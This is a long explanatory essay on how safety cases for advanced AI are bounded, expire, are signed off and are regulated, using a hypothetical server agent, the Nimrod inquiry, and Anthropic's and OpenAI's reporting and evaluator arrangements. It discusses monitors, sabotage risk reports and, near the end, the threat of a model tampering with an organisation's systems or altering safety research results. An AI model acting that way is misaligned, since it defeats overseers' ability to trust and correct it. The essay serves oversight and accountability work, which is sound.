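Long doubts that the methods of safety engineering can simply carry over to advanced AI. Engineers start by drawing a system boundary, usually with the parts they control inside and the environment outside. Nobody deals with some of the risks if the boundary is too tight, and engineers have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. They then specify the environment in which the system is supposed to be safe. Long argues that with advanced AI, these steps immediately run into unsolved scientific problems, the same ones studied in agent foundations, a field that asks what an agent is and how it pursues goals.

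A carmaker can list roads and weather, but people bring a public chatbot tax returns, medical symptoms and computer code, and no instrument measures how far a conversation differs from those in the tests. It can also be unclear what the boundary should contain. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether "the agent" is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), one running copy, the model with its memory and tools, or a cluster of copies that communicate. Each answer gives engineers something different to hold constant. For example, testing one copy of the server agent doesn't show how twenty copies behave when they can leave each other notes.

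OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard for safety cases to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

Defenders of the method can reply that nobody needs to approve a model for every possible use, because a safety case, as Feakins and colleagues define it, concerns a given context. Even if the server agent and a public chatbot run on the same model, the company can make a precise claim about the agent without vouching for the chatbot. The claim would limit who can use the agent, which tools it has and what jobs it does.

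*Bounded AI might be viable* adds to this approach the requirement that a system's effects stay within a safe region and that people can interrupt them before an accident becomes a disaster. The more a system can do, the faster people must be able to stop it. For example, an engineer has time to notice a mistake if an agent changes one server every ten minutes, but not if it changes a thousand at once.

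*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends dividing larger systems into subsystems, such as an agent and a classifier that monitors its output. The developer argues that each subsystem is unlikely to cause a disaster alone, then looks for disasters they could cause together. The second step is the harder one for the twenty copies of the server agent, because they form 190 pairs as well as larger groups.

This reply works well when the company enforces the limits outside the model, as it does with the database permission. It works less well when the limit is only a rule about use. A chatbot's terms can forbid weapons research, but the people who matter most will ignore the terms, so the developer has to rely on safeguards such as filters. Tools can also weaken a boundary. If an agent can run any command, it can write new tools, and a list of approved tools no longer describes what it can do.

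A condition that is enforced for one agent may also become only an assumption for a more capable one. If version 4 of the server agent is much better than version 3 at finding flaws in access-control software, the account restriction that contained version 3 may not contain version 4. The company would need to test the restriction against the new version, not just check that the settings are unchanged.

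## When does the claim expire?

The server-agent claim holds for "six months or until the model changes", so it has a fixed end date and an event that can end it early. The company could also have chosen continuous review, in which someone keeps checking the evidence and the claim holds as long as the checks pass.

Reviewing the claim on a fixed date catches changes that nobody noticed or thought to list, but it can catch them late. Suppose that about once every two years something makes the claim false, such as a new way to trick the agent through support tickets. If the company reviews the claim every six months, it will rely on a false claim for about three months each time, or an eighth of the time overall. An event trigger can end the claim on the day of the event, but only if the company listed that kind of event and somebody notices it. A claim that holds "until the model changes"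 would not expire when someone finds the new trick. Continuous review shortens the delay but costs more, and it stops detecting problems if the data stop arriving and nobody treats the gap as a warning.

### What happens on the last day

The server-agent claim doesn't specify whether the agent must stop after six months or may keep running until somebody objects. By contrast, when a website's security certificate expires, browsers block the page with a warning. In April 2025 browser makers and certificate issuers voted to cut the maximum life of these certificates in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. They reasoned that the facts behind a certificate, such as who controls the website, become less reliable with age. Issuers can also revoke a certificate early, but this event trigger often fails because browsers don't reliably find out, and the short lifetime makes up for that.

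Stopping a system on a fixed date can itself cause harm. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for more than 30 million people on Britain's O2 network. If the company makes the agent's login expire when the claim does, it needs engineers ready to take over its work.

Most product certificates have a gentler ending.

| Certificate | Usual maximum life | What happens at the end |
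|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140, for encryption modules that US agencies use | Five years | The module moves to a historical list; agencies can keep it in existing systems if they judge the risk acceptable |
| Common Criteria, for the security of IT products | Five years | The product moves to an archive list; its owners can keep using it |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment | Four or five years, depending on the system | The provider needs a reassessment to extend the certificate |

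The reasons for these limits differ. Encryption requirements change, so a module that passed under old rules may not meet the new ones. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to the historical list, even recent ones. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, which issues Common Criteria certificates, limits how long they last because attackers' methods improve and a product's resistance needs to be reassessed. The AI Act allows four years for sensitive uses such as biometric identification and five for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, but the article that sets these limits gives no reason for the difference.

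Five years is a long time for AI. A certificate issued in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, would still have been valid in November 2026. The AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

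Event triggers can also discourage improvements. A FIPS 140 certificate covers an exact version of a module, so a patch that fixes a security flaw can leave the module uncertified. An agency may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer version without a certificate. The server-agent claim has the same problem, since even a model update that makes the agent safer would end the claim. The company could deal with this by agreeing a shorter set of tests for small updates.

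### When time is part of the number

For some safety devices, the probability of failure depends on the time between tests. A valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high, for example, may sit idle for years and seize up without anyone noticing. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance such a device has already failed keeps rising until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it.

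If the device develops dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, the calculation is:

- Chance that it has failed t hours after a test: about λt
- Chance just before the next test: about λT
- Average over the whole interval: about λT/2

Engineers call this average the probability of failure on demand. If a device develops one fault per million hours and its owner tests it every year (8,760 hours), the probability is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044. If the owner tests it every five years, the probability is 0.022. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, puts devices between 0.001 and 0.01 in safety integrity level 2 and those between 0.01 and 0.1 in level 1, which is less demanding. Testing every five years instead of every year therefore drops the device a level.

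The formula assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, that repairs are quick, that emergencies are rare compared with tests and that every test finds every dangerous fault. The last assumption often fails. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, for example, and some valves can't be fully closed for a test while the plant is running.

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* shows how much this matters, using illustrative figures for a valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults per year. If staff test it only when the plant shuts down every four years, its average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032. They could also move the valve partway every three months, which would reveal the faults that make up 0.009 of the 0.016:

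- Faults that the partial test finds: 0.009 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.001
- Faults that only the full test finds: 0.007 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.014
- Total: 0.015

The partial test halves the probability, but running it every hour would still leave 0.014 because the rest is rarely checked.

The same arithmetic applies to the conditions of the server-agent claim. Staff need to be able to undo a bad change at least 99.9% of the time. If the undo function breaks about once every 1,000 days and staff test it with a weekly drill, it will stay broken for an average of 3.5 days before anyone finds out. That is 0.35% of the time, more than three times the 0.1% the claim allows. The company would need a drill every two days, and the drill would have to cover every kind of change the agent makes.

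### How long the evidence lasts

The same reasoning can set the end date of the whole claim, if the company can estimate how fast the risk grows. Suppose the risk starts at r, doubles every D months and must stay below a limit L. After t months it is r × 2^(t/D), so it reaches the limit when:

t = D × log₂(L/r)

If a company has shown only that the agent meets its limit, then r = L. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the claim expires on the day the tests end. For the claim to last one doubling time, the company has to show a rate of half the limit.

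If risk doubles every six months, the server-agent claim can last six months only if there is evidence that the starting rate is 1 in 200,000 or lower. By the rule of three, that takes about 600,000 clean runs, twice as many as it takes to show that the starting rate is within the limit of 1 in 100,000.

| Length of the claim | Clean runs if risk doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
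|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 600,000 | 424,000 | 357,000 |
| 6 months | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 424,000 |
| 12 months | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | 600,000 |

These figures keep the rate below the limit until the last day. If only the six-month average had to meet the limit, about 433,000 clean runs would be enough with a six-month doubling time, but the rate could exceed the limit towards the end. The company should decide whether the limit applies to each day or to the average before it sees the test results.

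The six-month window starts when the evidence is collected, not when the officer signs, so a company that takes a month to write up its tests has five months left. Renewal requires another 600,000 runs without an outage. An agent that really had reached the limit after six months would have only a 0.25% chance of passing, so the company would first have to make it safer.

The formula assumes that risk grows smoothly, but risk can jump when someone publishes a new attack or the vendor releases a new model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. The formula also needs a doubling time, and nobody has measured one for severe outages. If the server agent and its surroundings stay the same, its risk may not grow at all.

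Growth in what AI models can do is only a rough guide to how fast risk grows, because twice the ability doesn't mean twice the harm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities useful for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. For risks that depend on those abilities, the fast rise is a reason to assume a short doubling time, but the difficulty of measurement makes it hard to say how short. A company that thinks the doubling time is between three and twelve months should use three, so its 600,000 clean runs would support a claim for only three months.

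### Reporting cycles at AI developers

Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Since July 2026, each report has described the company's models and practices as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with individual models and to stay applicable for several months. Both are harder if staff have to add last-minute changes.

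The August 2026 report used the full 30 days. Its coverage date was 15 July, and it came out on 14 August. It did not cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the coverage date. Thezvi commented that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems "quite a while".

An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took longer, appearing on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If risk doubled every six months, it would have risen by about half between the coverage date and METR's review. A reader needs the coverage date, not just the publication date, to calculate this.

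A new model can fall outside a report's claim well before the next report is due. METR (2026) pointed out in a review of the February report that its claim covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic assessed that model separately in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, about six weeks after the February report.

Under Anthropic's policy, certain events require a risk analysis. The company must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the day staff start using the model, so a slow assessment delays the deadline.

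Neither trigger covers a safeguard that fails. The biological weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off until April 2026, but Constantin reported that the company published its corrected risk rating in the August report. The policy allows this delay because Anthropic generally reports departures from its described safeguards in the next risk report. Readers could have relied on the February rating of "very low" for months after Anthropic fixed the filters. A better trigger would require a prompt correction whenever the company discovers that a condition behind a published rating was false.

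Nothing in the policy stops Anthropic from using or selling a model if a report is overdue. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it missed an earlier deadline in 2024, when it completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had ended. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one pushed staff towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. The three-day delay probably made no difference to safety, and rushed tests are a real problem, but a deadline that the company can miss and then extend only sets a target for staff and does not make the company's claim expire.

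The 2024 policy also required Anthropic to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months. If progress doubled, which the policy illustrates as 81-fold growth in a year, it would take less than four. Unlike a calendar date, a trigger based on growth comes sooner when progress speeds up. The current policy has dropped this trigger and relies on Anthropic's judgement of what is "significantly more capable".

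Anthropic has also tried to define how long a claim lasts by which models it covers. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, notes that the argument also extended to future models within a specified scope. This means the developer doesn't need a new report for every small improvement. But the evidence still becomes outdated, so a scope also needs an end date.

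**OpenAI and the EU Code.** OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its Model Report for its most capable models. This is the risk document that the EU's Code of Practice requires. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
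- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

OpenAI will also reassess the risk and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, uses or integrations that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident. These follow the Code's triggers. When a developer deliberately changes a model, the Code requires it to finish updating the report before releasing the change, which is stricter than a deadline that starts after release.

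OpenAI also lists foreseeable conditions under which its justification may fail. The list is useful because staff write it before they have a reason to defend a model already on sale. If OpenAI published the list, outsiders could watch for those conditions too.

### Changes that leave the model untouched

OpenAI's exception for unchanged capabilities leaves a gap, because a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Users find better prompts, and programmers build tools that let the model do things it could not do at release. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

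A safety margin on a test score therefore also affects how long the claim stays valid. If the margin is ten percentage points, and better prompting and tools add two points a month, the margin lasts five months. A developer that sets a margin without estimating this growth doesn't know when its claim will expire.

A safety claim can also expire because attackers improve. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for protection against known chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". A filter that stopped every known attack in January may fail in March because someone has posted a new attack online. A developer that reassesses its safeguards only when the model changes won't retest the filter in response.

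Risk can also fall over time. A model that is good at exploiting particular software flaws becomes less dangerous once people have patched them. A company could cite changes like this to renew a claim, but it should not count on them in advance.

The server agent's claim needs a broader expiry condition than "until the model changes". It should also expire if the agent's instructions, tools or permissions change, if the systems it works on change, or if staff learn of a new method of attack. The six-month date covers changes that nobody recognises.

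### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that helps developers keep a safety case up to date after release. In other industries, engineers usually write the case before deployment and revise it by hand, which is slow and expensive. The proposal combines two methods used for driverless cars. Developers write the argument in a form that a computer can partly check, and they attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and when the measurement passes the limit, the software flags the claims that depend on it. People then decide whether to revise the argument or restrict the model. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety-case template for AI and cyberattacks.

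The number of severe outages is the obvious indicator for the server agent, but it can miss a large increase in risk. At its limit, the agent would cause an average of 1.2 severe outages over six months and 120,000 runs, and an alarm set at four would go off by chance only about 3% of the time. If the agent became four times as dangerous as the limit allows, the alarm would still fail to go off in 29% of six-month periods. When it did go off, customers would already have lost service four times.

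A count of near misses gives an earlier warning. If staff normally undo about 20 of the agent's changes in a month, a month with 40 would stand out well before anyone could detect a rise in outages. The company would still need to check that near misses and outages have similar causes, because an increase in trivial typing errors would trigger the warning without making an outage more likely.

Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the original argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks. An indicator can detect only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to measure. Anthropic's contractor platforms are a hard case because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. An indicator that counted blocked requests would have shown zero, which could mean that nobody was misusing the models or that no monitoring was running. The system should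 therefore treat missing data as a failed check.

With these changes, the last part of the server-agent claim might read:

> The claim holds until 1 June 2027, six months after the last test. It ends earlier if the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions change, if staff undo more than 40 of the agent's changes in a month, or if the monitoring data stop for more than a day. When the claim ends, the agent's account loses access and staff engineers take over.

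## Who signs, and what does the signature commit them to?

The server-agent claim allows for about 1.2 severe outages in six months. By signing it, the chief technology officer confirms that they have read the evidence and think the agent's work is worth that many outages. They also commit to keeping the conditions in force and stopping the agent when the claim ends. An outage that happens while everything works as described doesn't break this commitment, but letting the agent run for a month after staff stopped the weekly undo drill would, even if no outage followed.

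### Four roles

The officer should not be the only person behind the claim. A sound approval involves four roles, and each answers a different question.

| Role | For the server agent | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The engineers who built and tested it | What does the evidence show? |
| Independent reviewer | A testing firm that the engineers neither choose nor manage | Does the evidence support the claim? |
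| Risk acceptor | The chief technology officer | Is the remaining risk worth taking? |
| Authority that can forbid deployment | The board or, if the company is a bank, perhaps its regulator | May the company take this risk at all? |

A reviewer can find the claim well supported and still think the limit far too high, so a favorable review does not amount to acceptance. The acceptor weighs the outages against what the company gains from the agent. The authority also has to consider customers, who lose service in an outage and get little of the gain. Even if the authority raises no objection, the acceptor is still responsible for the decision, as a British nuclear operator is after ONR has given permission.

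### What a signatory needs

The officer who signs doesn't need to know as much as the author. The officer can't repeat 300,000 test runs, but should be able to explain how the claim is most likely to be wrong, for example because the tests contained no database migrations. Otherwise, the officer is relying on the engineers' confidence.

The officer also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to use it. If the safety case arrives on Friday and the company has told customers that the agent starts on Monday, the officer cannot realistically refuse.

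The consequences for the officer who signs are harder to get right. If nobody traces bad decisions back to the officer, signing anything is the easy choice. But if the company dismisses the officer after any severe outage, even a sound claim is risky for the officer to sign, because an agent exactly at its limit will probably cause at least one severe outage in six months. The officer would then refuse good systems or argue that each outage wasn't severe. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the officer was careless, which an investigator can judge only if the company has kept a record of what the officer read and asked.

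### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called it a pure technical failure, in which leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He had led the official inquiry, and his 2009 Nimrod Review focused on the aircraft's safety case, which three organisations had completed the year before the fire.

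The roles in the Nimrod safety case were formally separate. According to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the case with a Ministry of Defence project team, which also accepted the risks. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

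BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the criticisms reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company still gave the other parties the impression that the work was finished and that they could sign it off. The review found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

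QinetiQ, the reviewer, never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the decisive meeting, did not read BAE Systems' reports and still supported the sign-off.

**The acceptor.** *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, describes how the project team gave a relatively junior person the job of managing the safety case, without enough supervision. The team also didn't read the reports carefully, and it later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". The wing commander who signed off the case had not checked it carefully, and had risen to air commodore by the time the article was published.

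Nearly everyone involved already assumed that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm that belief. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists common failings of safety cases, including being written to give the desired answer, ignoring ageing and lacking input from the people who operate the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also criticised auditors for checking how a company produces its safety case rather than whether the case is right.

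Extra signatures add protection only if the signatories check the evidence themselves. Suppose each of three organisations would notice a fatal flaw 70% of the time if it read the evidence. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, assuming their mistakes are independent. If two of them sign because they trust the first, the chance is 30%. The Nimrod case was worse, because the organisation the others trusted knew the work was unfinished.

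The fourth role was also weak. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, paid for the safety case, accepted the risk and regulated its own airworthiness while under pressure to cut costs. After the review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as a separate regulator in 2010. It also made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life from the aircraft they operate.

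### Sign-off at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, in-house experts write the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Under Anthropic's policy, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the decision afterwards. The trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock.

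The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, and so may help decide whether their own decision needs approval from above. The two executives' approval is enough even when they conclude that a risk is substantial, as long as they judge that the benefits justify it without relying on a comparison with competitors. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level, which they think would add little burden.

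Independent review often comes too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's board and trust normally see the report only after the executives have approved it. External reviewers receive it within a week of the board and trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and trust see the report, but hasn't committed to this.

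A full external review is compulsory only if a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public report omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate outside review of whether it followed its procedures. That review doesn't check whether the company's conclusions were right, and Haddon-Cave criticised this kind of audit.

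Anthropic's staff provide a further check. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and they can anonymously report breaches of the policy. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. But many people had access to the documents in the Nimrod project too, so the check depends on some of those 200 staff reading the report closely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advising on risk from accepting it. An internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and explicitly accepts any residual risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members, so the reviewers owe their positions to the person they advise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff,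 and another before its release.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to the fourth role. It can review the leadership's decisions, and it can halt a release under the terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted for the company's 2025 restructuring. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so it is more independent than the advisory group but still part of the organisation.

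Both companies therefore identify the acceptor by position, and anyone can find out who holds that position. Each chief executive also answers for revenue. Federal authorizing officials have a similar conflict, since they usually run the work that a system supports. But a chief executive's decision about a frontier model can affect people who have no connection with the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

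Since October 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside both companies. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it gives outsiders deep access and has them report what they conclude. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools.

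OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Began in October 2026 | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
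| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | One report; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request them for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them; its board committee receives the full text |

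*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) focuses on the lack of a veto, which is the main protection in Anthropic's arrangement. The limits of that protection became visible within three weeks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential details that might speed up its rivals.

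That reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they can't check the reasoning themselves and have to trust METR, much as the project team trusted BAE Systems. METR has less reason to mislead them, because it isn't selling the product.

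OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Disputes can go as far as the Safety and Security Committee.

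Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem free to speak to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

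Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test and the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs don't show it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits essential. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes a conversation with an employee less useful to readers than it would be to an internal reviewer.

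Under one of the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Under the other, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a supplier that helps to fix a system has a role closer to the author's than to the reviewer's.

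Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI wants a chance to fix problems before evaluators disclose them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if evaluators find that a published safety claim is wrong, readers keep relying on the claim until the finding is disclosed.

None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. The evaluators are reviewers with better access than before, and the companies still accept the risk themselves. Access was not enough in the Nimrod case either, because QinetiQ had the reports but did not read them.

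### What the law attaches to a published claim

A published safety claim can now have legal consequences. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers, including for failing to follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

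If a developer announces that its filters cover every user while its managers know of a platform without filters, the exemption would be unlikely to apply. If nobody knew about the platform, the outcome would probably depend on whether the developer had made a reasonable effort to find such gaps. The law can therefore encourage developers to check their claims. It also encourages vagueness, because the attorney general can compare "our filters cover every user" with the facts far more easily than "the risk is low". A developer that publishes all five parts of an acceptance claim gives the attorney general more statements to test than one that only says the risk is low.

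Under SB 53, the penalty falls on the company, and no executive has to certify the claim personally. By contrast, US law has since 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and either can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to verify what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California still doesn't fill the fourth role, because a developer doesn't need the state's approval to release a model.

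The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can therefore forbid deployment, though providers don't need its approval before releasing a model. The AI Act allows these fines when a provider gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

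The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The inquiry doesn't establish that either company broke the law, but it means a regulator may compare what the companies published with what their staff knew.

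No US statute requires government approval before a developer releases a frontier model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three proposals in Congress as of 4 December, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

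The government has already blocked models once without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Export controls concern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor substitute for a published risk limit that developers could try to meet.

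### Who should set the limit

*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) discusses Norwegian oil and gas, where regulations leave operators to define how much risk is acceptable, much as the EU's Code of Practice does for AI developers. The paper argues that the authorities should set the limit instead, because a company doesn't bear all the losses from an accident. Some fall on the environment, or on other companies whose reputation suffers, so a limit that suits the operator will generally be too lax for society.

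Some invented figures show how far apart the two limits can be. A developer expects to earn $200 million from releasing a model, and users would gain another $300 million. A catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth.

- Highest chance of catastrophe the developer would accept: $200 million ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 500
- Highest chance society would accept: $500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 2,000

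An honest developer with perfect information would therefore set its limit four times too high. Better tests wouldn't help, because the difference comes from who bears the losses. Even society's figure here comes only from comparing costs and benefits, and a regulator could reasonably demand a lower risk for an irreversible disaster.

The argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know the model best. They built it and see its failures first, and an authority that sets detailed rules may set the wrong ones. Anthropic's policy states that the company can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A regulator is unlikely to know this if the developer doesn't.

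This argument supports letting developers estimate the risk much more strongly than it supports letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the manufacturer knows the aircraft and calculates its failure rates, while the FAA sets the limits they have to meet. Knowing how a model works doesn't give a developer any special insight into how many deaths the public should tolerate. Anthropic largely agrees. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

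The separation is less clear for AI than for aircraft, because somebody has to convert the regulator's limit into a test score, and the developer knows the most about how to do that. A lenient conversion would make a strict limit ineffective, so the regulator would need its own experts to challenge the conversion, as well as access to the unredacted evidence.

Such experts are scarce, and the companies want them too. Since finishing work on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser OpenAI. Another writer went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of safety incidents under SB 53.

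## How complete are the claims AI developers publish?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains one of the most detailed safety claims an AI developer has published. More than 60 of its 186 pages concern misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic worries that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, the model might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic rates this risk "low".

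### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

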